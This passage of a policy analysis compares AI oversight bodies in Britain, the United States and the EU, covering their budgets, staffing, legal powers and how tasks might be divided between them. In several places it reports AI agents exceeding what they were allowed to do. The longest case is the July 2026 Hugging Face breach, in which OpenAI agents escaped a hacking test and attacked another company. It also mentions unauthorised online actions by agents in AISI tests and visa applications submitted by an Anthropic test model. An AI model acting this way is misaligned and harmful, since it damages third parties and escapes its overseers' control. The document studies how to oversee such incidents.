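Officials also restricted what the centre could publish. In May the White House had it remove an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. A month later, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre kept testing models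 for internal use. Congress began asking about the halt in August, but the centre had not resumed publishing by November.

The centre's tests seem to have had little effect on the biggest decision of the year. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable because of concerns about what the models could do. The centre appears to have tested one of the models days before that model went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among the president's advisers, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. The centre had relevant knowledge but little authority, and its superiors disagreed about what they wanted.

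In October CNA reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had already invited Kratsios to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told AP that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

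Critics of this arrangement fear that officials could soften or hide findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because officials who work near the president may have more say in decisions but less freedom to publish findings that embarrass him. The Vaccine Taskforce reported to a prime minister too, but a separate regulator checked the vaccines it bought, whereas nobody outside the government can check an assessment that the centre does not publish.

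### Six times the money, or eight?

AP says the American centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer says the institute has almost six times as much as the centre. The figures differ mainly because Transformer counts a $10 million loan to the centre from a government technology fund. The centre receives the loan over two years, so Transformer puts its 2026 funding at $15 million.

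The New York Times converts £360 million into about $480 million, and at that rate AISI's £66 million is worth $88 million. The two ratios are then

88 / 15 ≈ 5.9 and 88 / 10 = 8.8.

The first matches Transformer's figure. The second is slightly above AP's, perhaps because of a different exchange rate or year. AP's figure implies a British budget of about $80 million. Including the loan better shows what the centre could spend in 2026, while leaving it out better shows its lasting support. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre had received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, although the models had become far more capable. Reich presumably meant that Congress had not given the centre its own budget.

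The £360 million is the government's total funding for AISI, not a yearly budget, so comparing it with the centre's $10 million would exaggerate the funding gap, making it look 48-fold. AISI has only about three times as many staff as the centre, and that is the relevant ratio for comparing team size.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office opened in 2024 inside the European Commission, the EU's executive. It has the broadest mandate of the three bodies and the clearest conflict between its duties. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the office enforces the law on general-purpose models while also encouraging businesses to adopt AI and supporting European AI companies. Only one of its six units handles AI safety, and others cover robotics, innovation policy and health.

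A separate unit gives safety staff a clearer purpose but does not free them from political pressure. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises reporting that fears about Europe's competitiveness have slowed implementation of the AI Act. The Commission's president and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because other countries might not follow. As with the American offshore oil regulator, the pressure seems to come more from leaders above the unit than from colleagues in other units.

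Estimates of staff numbers differ too. According to the Commission's page in May 2026, the office had more than 125 people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later told a member of the European Parliament that it had over 140, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In August, a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

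The AI Office's unit for the most capable models is much smaller than the office as a whole. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* counts 37, while Virkkunen said it had over 40. The difference may come from how vacancies or support staff were counted. AP reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. In October, Uuk still put the safety unit at about 40, so either the new staff had not all arrived or AP had mistaken the existing unit for a new one. The AI Office as a whole is bigger than AISI, but the team that does comparable work is less than half AISI's size.

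Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher, thinks the work will probably need more than 150 people. Hiring has been slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales can't match what AI companies offer. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the head of the whole office also ran the unit. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official who has a doctorate in neuroscience but had not worked directly on AI safety. The office has still attracted some strong specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions recruits from Google, Oxford and AISI.

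#### Powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to an AI model, require safety measures, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that national authorities handle most other AI products, which spares the AI Office much work.

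The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand far more than AISI can ask for. They can demand a model's source code and its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. They can ask for the same access the company gives its own employees, and make the company switch off any logs that would reveal what they are testing. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the tests, after checking whether they have had contracts with AI companies in the past year. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence that the company broke the law.

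The law gives these powers to the Commission as a whole. A 36-person unit can recommend that a company lose access to a market of 27 countries, but the Commission has to make the decision. The unit therefore has a fairly narrow job and a small team but lacks these powers itself, so its real authority will depend on how often its superiors accept its advice.

### The first information requests

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, but sources give different dates. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in Europe, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. That is too late for the first requests, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs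 pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, after Virkkunen said the Commission had used its powers that week. The 24th was a Monday, which fits her account.

The companies had a legal duty to reply, though the commentary also leaves this unclear. The European Commission's *Article 91* gives the rule for models, which is that a provider "shall supply the information requested". The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and EU law does include simple requests that a company may ignore, but as Mondaq describes them, those apply to certain AI systems, meaning products built with a model. According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't reply will first get another request, and risks a fine if it ignores that one as well.

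The Commission sent two sets of questions. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from over 30 companies about safety and security. The article probably combined the two sets, since Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every provider.

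The Commission has since gone further. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure facilities to test advanced models itself and was discussing this with Anthropic and OpenAI. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned both companies about safety incidents. These are early steps in an investigation, and unlike AISI, the Commission had no public record of test results.

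Even the Commission's strong powers may not cover every danger. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a restricted test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing that a company does before releasing a model, so it is unclear how far the Commission could have acted, though Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that the Commission works too slowly for such a fast-changing subject and that its enforcement is not good enough.

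Others worry that the safety unit will become too narrow. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, has urged the Commission not to spend all its effort on hacking and loss of control. The law also covers manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which are harder to measure and attract fewer headlines. Biber's research suggests that broad agencies are most likely to neglect duties like these. The British government avoided the problem by telling AISI not to concentrate on bias, which makes AISI easier to manage but leaves bias for others to deal with.

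### What the comparison can separate

The British and American bodies are the most similar pair. Both test frontier models, neither can compel a company to cooperate, and both belong to departments that want their country's AI industry to grow. Britain's AISI has a better public record, but it has about three times the staff and roughly six to nine times the money, depending on whether one counts the loan. Its leaders also have closer links to the government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also an AI adviser to the prime minister. Any of these differences could explain AISI's better record.

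AISI's success may also have increased its freedom. In *Reflections on AISI*, its departing chief scientist writes that people tend to give an unusual team in government more freedom when it gets results, and that bureaucratic obstacles had in many ways diminished during his time there. If success does lead to more freedom, that would partly explain any finding that the freest teams had the best results.

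The American centre can be compared more cleanly with its own past. In June 2026 it stopped publishing reports because senior officials told it to, although its job, budget and staff had not suddenly changed. Its small team and narrow mandate did not prevent this. Testing continued in private, so the halt doesn't show that the testing got worse, and the government may have had good reasons to keep details of dangerous models secret. But researchers, smaller companies and other governments lost a source of information.

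The American centre could not stop a company from exporting a model, but the Commerce Department, which it is part of, could. This makes it harder to treat the centre as an evaluator without powers, since an American developer may have cooperated with it partly out of fear of the department. AISI has less of this advantage, because the leading developers are mostly American.

The best evidence on legal powers comes from the EU's copyright questions. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent them to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. If these were largely the same companies, many that had avoided informal talks answered once the law required it. Publicity about the summer's hacking incidents may also have encouraged them to reply,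 and replies can be incomplete. The summaries these companies go on to publish will be a better test of whether the new powers changed anything.

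## Which AI oversight tasks belong together, and which belong apart?

Testing AI models and investigating incidents belong together because both need the same scarce engineers. Promoting the industry and enforcing rules against it belong in separate bodies, as the history of nuclear power and offshore oil suggests. It is harder to say whether testers should also be able to punish companies, because companies may then tell them less.

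### Six tasks and fifteen pairs

Testers measure what models can do and try to break their safeguards. Investigators find out why something went wrong. Rule-writers decide what companies must do, and enforcers make them do it. Promoters help the industry grow, and coordinators stop government departments from contradicting one another. A government could divide these six tasks among separate bodies in 203 ways, so it is easier to take the tasks two at a time and ask what happens when one body does both.

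| Pair | What joining them gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and investigating | The same engineers can reproduce a failure | Investigators may not admit that their own tests missed it |
| Testing and writing rules | Rules ask for things that someone can measure | Rules may cover only what existing tests measure |
| Testing and enforcing | A dangerous result leads quickly to an order | Companies tell testers less |
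| Testing and promoting | Good results help careful firms to sell | Officials have a reason to soften bad results |
| Testing and coordinating | Departments hear about dangers directly | Senior officials can more easily hold back findings |
| Investigating and writing rules | Lessons become rules without a second agency's agreement | Investigators have to judge their own rules |
| Investigating and enforcing | One body gathers the evidence once | Witnesses who fear punishment say little |
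| Investigating and promoting | Investigators know the firms | They have a reason to play down an accident |
| Investigating and coordinating | Police and cyber defenders learn of an attack sooner | Investigators can't easily criticise the government's own response |
| Writing and enforcing rules | Enforcers can repair a rule that fails | One body may stretch its own rules |
| Writing rules and promoting | Rule-writers notice the costs | Rules may be too weak |
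| Writing rules and coordinating | Departments' rules conflict less | Every department can delay a rule |
| Enforcing and promoting | Little that hiring from industry wouldn't provide | Growth may come before the law |
| Enforcing and coordinating | Companies get fewer duplicate demands | Politicians can interfere in individual cases |
| Promoting and coordinating | Grants, contracts and training support the same aims | Safety agencies answer to someone who wants growth |

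Some of these losses are easier to limit than others. A body that tests models and investigates incidents can ask an outsider to examine its own mistakes. AISI would have needed an outside examiner in July 2026, when agents in its tests took actions online that it had not authorised. A body that investigates and enforces can protect witnesses' statements. American law, for example, keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives engineers less reason to stay silent.

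The conflict between promoting and enforcing is harder to limit because it affects what the agency's leader wants. There is a milder version when one government funds both. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reports that the money for AISI came in the same package as £60 million more for a fund that backs British AI companies. AISI's staff don't hand out those grants, so the arrangement seems tolerable as long as nobody asks them to protect the fund's investments.

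### An evaluator without powers

IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes the design that Britain, the United States and Japan first chose for their institutes. Each was a technical government body with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. The institutes did research, contributed to standards and worked with companies and other governments. A government can set up such a body without a new law, and companies may be more open with it than with a regulator.

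The main objection is that everyone can ignore it. Transformer says neither the AI companies nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to listen to the American testing centre. Companies can also stop cooperating. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October 2026 that AISI had "once again" received access to major American models before their release, which implies it had lost access for a time. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the new tests followed work with the American government as well as with developers, so a British evaluator may need the American government's goodwill too.

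IAPS adds that some analysts think these institutes duplicate existing standards bodies, or that their closeness to industry could affect their impartiality. A right to demand access would reduce the risk to impartiality, because testers would no longer have to please the companies to see their models.

### A legal right of access

An evaluator with a right of access would resemble the American accident boards, which can demand evidence but can't order changes. It could examine a model that the company would rather not show, and choose when to do so. But if it found a problem, it would still have to persuade someone else to act, as the accident investigators did over the DC-10's cargo door. For a British evaluator, the right would also be less useful than it sounds, because most leading developers are American and could keep some models out of Britain.

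Adding the power to enforce would solve the first problem at some cost in candour. Suppose that a voluntary evaluator learns of 80 per cent of serious flaws and that companies fix 60 per cent of those it reports, so they fix 48 per cent of all flaws. If companies fixed 95 per cent of the flaws that an enforcer reported, the enforcer would do better as long as it still learned of more than

0.48 / 0.95 ≈ 51 per cent

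of them. These figures are invented, but on them an enforcer could lose over a third of its information and still come out ahead. A right of access makes a larger loss less likely, although it can't force engineers to volunteer their doubts.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would divide these powers. Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the Commerce Department should be able to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. The evaluator would not have to punish anyone, and a judge would protect the company from a careless official.

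Critics object most that the draft would override some state laws on AI safety. thezvi argues that it falls well short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had demanded in exchange. Cimino replied that the company would revise the text to leave states an important role in areas such as a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Speed is another difficulty, since a court may need weeks to hear a case and agents can do damage in hours. Judges can issue emergency orders, but only if someone brings them evidence quickly.

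### One regulator or several?

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. A single regulator has obvious appeal for people whom software has treated unfairly. Someone whom three AI systems turn down for a job, a loan and a benefit may now have to work out which of several regulators handles each complaint. A single regulator would also be unable to leave difficult cases to another regulator.

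Under the committee's proposal, though, one body would have to understand hiring, policing and medicine as well as frontier models. It could end up like the Care Quality Commission, whose inspectors had to judge services they barely knew. Specialist divisions would help, but they would recreate some of the old boundaries inside a new organisation.

Some American legislators want to go further. Companion bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, described in Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules and review models. The bills would halt the development of systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until that review worked, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The pause would keep companies from getting ahead of the department while it hired its staff.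 But the president can fire a cabinet secretary at will, so a president who wanted faster growth could have the department promote AI instead. Both bills are still in committee.

The alternative is to leave AI to the regulators of each industry and give them shared technical help. A medicines regulator already knows how a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient, and it could borrow engineers to find out why a model made one. AISI already does some of this. Transformer reports that AISI contributes to regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which defends Britain against hackers.

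Sector regulators are badly placed to deal with a fault in an AI model itself. If a hospital, a bank and a school all use the same model, three regulators may ask its developer for the same documents, or each may assume that another has checked it. It would make more sense for one specialist body to oversee the model and for sector regulators to oversee its uses in the fields they know. The specialist body and the sector regulators would need a duty to share information, because a hospital may be the first to notice a fault that also affects the bank.

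### The American bills

In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to give the American testing centre a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) says the bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, twice what the centre had received. A legal basis would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and the stability might attract better staff.

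Obernolte called his own bill's funding "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right figure. He also doubted the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, a rare case of a legislature setting a team's size directly. He proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that proposal too. FedScoop reports that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a House hearing in July that the centre needed resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

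Neither a bigger budget nor legal status would make anyone follow the centre's advice. A separate draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, is meant to give the centre more influence. According to Transformer, the centre would leave the standards institute but stay in the Commerce Department, and would license private organisations to audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft has made little progress, mainly because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws.

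Private auditors can pay engineers more than a government can, and if they did most of the auditing, the central agency could stay small. But companies that choose their own auditors may hire the most lenient ones. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Factories had chosen and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. An AI law could copy all three measures, although far fewer people can audit a frontier model than can measure factory emissions.

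Some legislators have discussed moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience of national security work. But any other department or agency would have its own interests. The Pentagon, for example, buys AI systems. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that the intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating models, but they would probably publish even less. Obernolte's bill calls only for a study of moving the centre out of the standards institute while keeping it within the Commerce Department.

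The November elections changed the prospects for all these bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks compulsory incident reporting might attract that many Republicans, but is less hopeful about a strong standalone AI law.

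### The EU's specialist unit

The European Union has put a small safety unit inside an office that also promotes AI. The unit can concentrate on the most dangerous models while the wider office supplies lawyers and contacts with national authorities. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counts 34 more people in a separate regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for another 38 enforcement staff, whose posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

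With so few people, the office has to choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and act before a major incident. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because neither had yet produced a visible "warning shot".

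The strongest objection is Lazaro Cabrera's warning in Dagens PS that focusing on hacking and loss of control would neglect other harms. Manipulation is one example. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald points out that a chatbot can persuade people who know what it is. Proving that a chatbot changed how someone voted might also take years, while an official can check a label in a minute.

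Neglect is a real risk, but the safety unit doesn't have to cover everything to prevent it. Another team in the Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that covers risks to elections and children. That law now applies to ChatGPT as a search engine, but not to how OpenAI builds its models. According to Uuk's summary of her work, Böswald recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments. This would keep each team's purpose clear, but somebody would also need to check for harms that neither team is working on.

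### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after ordering federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Gulf News, it coordinates the government's efforts to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. It also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and religious groups. It therefore combines coordination and promotion with some responsibility for safety.

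Its four leaders already run other organisations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chairman. His deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force has 120 days to give the president a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. If the period runs from the meeting, the deadline is 12 February 2027. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches.

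CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes committees on reporting and response under Michael, critical infrastructure under Kupor, and law enforcement under Ferguson. Michael is to work out how companies should warn the government about breaches and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders have already told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

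The case for this arrangement is that it can start immediately, because its leaders have powers in their own agencies. Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The Justice Department set up its own task force in November to protect AI from hostile states and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). But Ferguson now helps lead a body that promotes American AI and also chairs an agency that may have to take American AI companies to court. Michael would receive those companies' warnings on behalf of a department that buys their products.

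Trahan objects, in Hindustan Times, that the Force has no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. That seems right, since CNA reports that the White House set up the group itself, for 120 days. Unless the president extends that term, someone else may have to take over its reporting channel in February. The Force also mainly produces advice, and its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's account of a Bloomberg report.

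### The National Agentic Security Unit

Britain is creating a National Agentic Security Unit with a much narrower job: investigating and responding to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. The October 2026 Budget gave it £40 million. Professional Security reports the unit's purpose and funding but not its powers, staff or parent department.

Two weeks before the Budget, the Cabinet Office said the NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to such incidents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. A separate unit could keep people ready for an incident without taking AISI staff away from testing. It could also investigate accidents in AISI's own tests. But it will compete with AISI and the NCSC for the same engineers, and it would be wasteful for each of them to build its own team to reconstruct what an agent had done.

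Combining investigation with response also puts evidence at risk, because people trying to stop an attack may wipe a computer that an investigator would want to keep. The unit could assign different staff to each job and require responders to copy records before deleting anything, except when the delay would be dangerous.

The new unit's usefulness will depend heavily on whether companies have to answer its questions. The government has said only that it will consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, using a cyber security bill now before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told ITPro that the October plans put no obligation on AI developers. She added that any reporting duty might apply only to the "victims" who run essential services. If so, the unit would have to investigate agents without a right to see their developers'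 records.

### Who would have handled the Hugging Face breach?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, reaching a database that its live service used. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

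The table shows how each arrangement would handle the breach if that arrangement already existed with the powers its supporters want or, for the newest bodies, the powers they are known to have.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the breach | Who demands records | Who orders a halt | Who publishes findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator without powers | The evaluator, if a company tells it | Nobody | Nobody | The evaluator, unless ministers object |
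| Evaluator with a right of access | The evaluator, if a company tells it | The evaluator | Nobody | The evaluator |
| Single AI regulator | The regulator, if the law requires reports | The regulator | The regulator, within its own country | The regulator |
| Sector regulators | Perhaps a privacy regulator | That regulator, for personal data | Probably nobody | That regulator |
| US centre with private auditors | OpenAI's auditor | The auditor, as far as its licence allows | Nobody | Depends on the licence |
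| EU AI Office | The office, if OpenAI has to report | The Commission | The Commission, if the law covers the test | The Commission |
| Super Intelligence Force | Michael's committee, if OpenAI warns it | The FTC or Justice Department | A court, if either agency has a case | The president decides |
| National Agentic Security Unit | The unit, if a company tells it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

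Polo is right that reports from victims are not enough, but reports from developers alone would not be enough either. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, but not who was behind it. OpenAI could not report before 20 July, a week after the attack ended, because it did not know what its agents had done. If both had been required to report to the same body, that body could have taken Hugging Face's description on 16 July and asked the handful of companies running large hacking tests to search their records, which might have saved several days.

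Sector regulation is least suited to this case. No industry regulator is responsible for what an AI developer's agents do during a test, and Hugging Face is not a bank, a hospital or a power company. A privacy regulator could ask about any personal data in the database, but that would explain only a small part of what went wrong.

The EU has the strongest powers on paper, and its law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But OpenAI might have argued that it had no duty to report because the law exempts tests done before a model's release. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the reporting duty to any test that affects somebody else's computers.

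Nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped this attack, since it was over before the company knew it was responsible. But a regulator could have ordered OpenAI afterwards to suspend similar experiments until an outsider had checked the barriers around them. Such an order would be safest if it expired after a few days unless a court extended it, because a mistaken one could interrupt the research that developers do to find such weaknesses.

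OpenAI published its technical report in August, and METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Outsiders learned a great deal, but presumably only because OpenAI let METR see its records. Another company could refuse access, and under most of the arrangements in the table, no public body could be sure of being able to publish an account of what happened instead.
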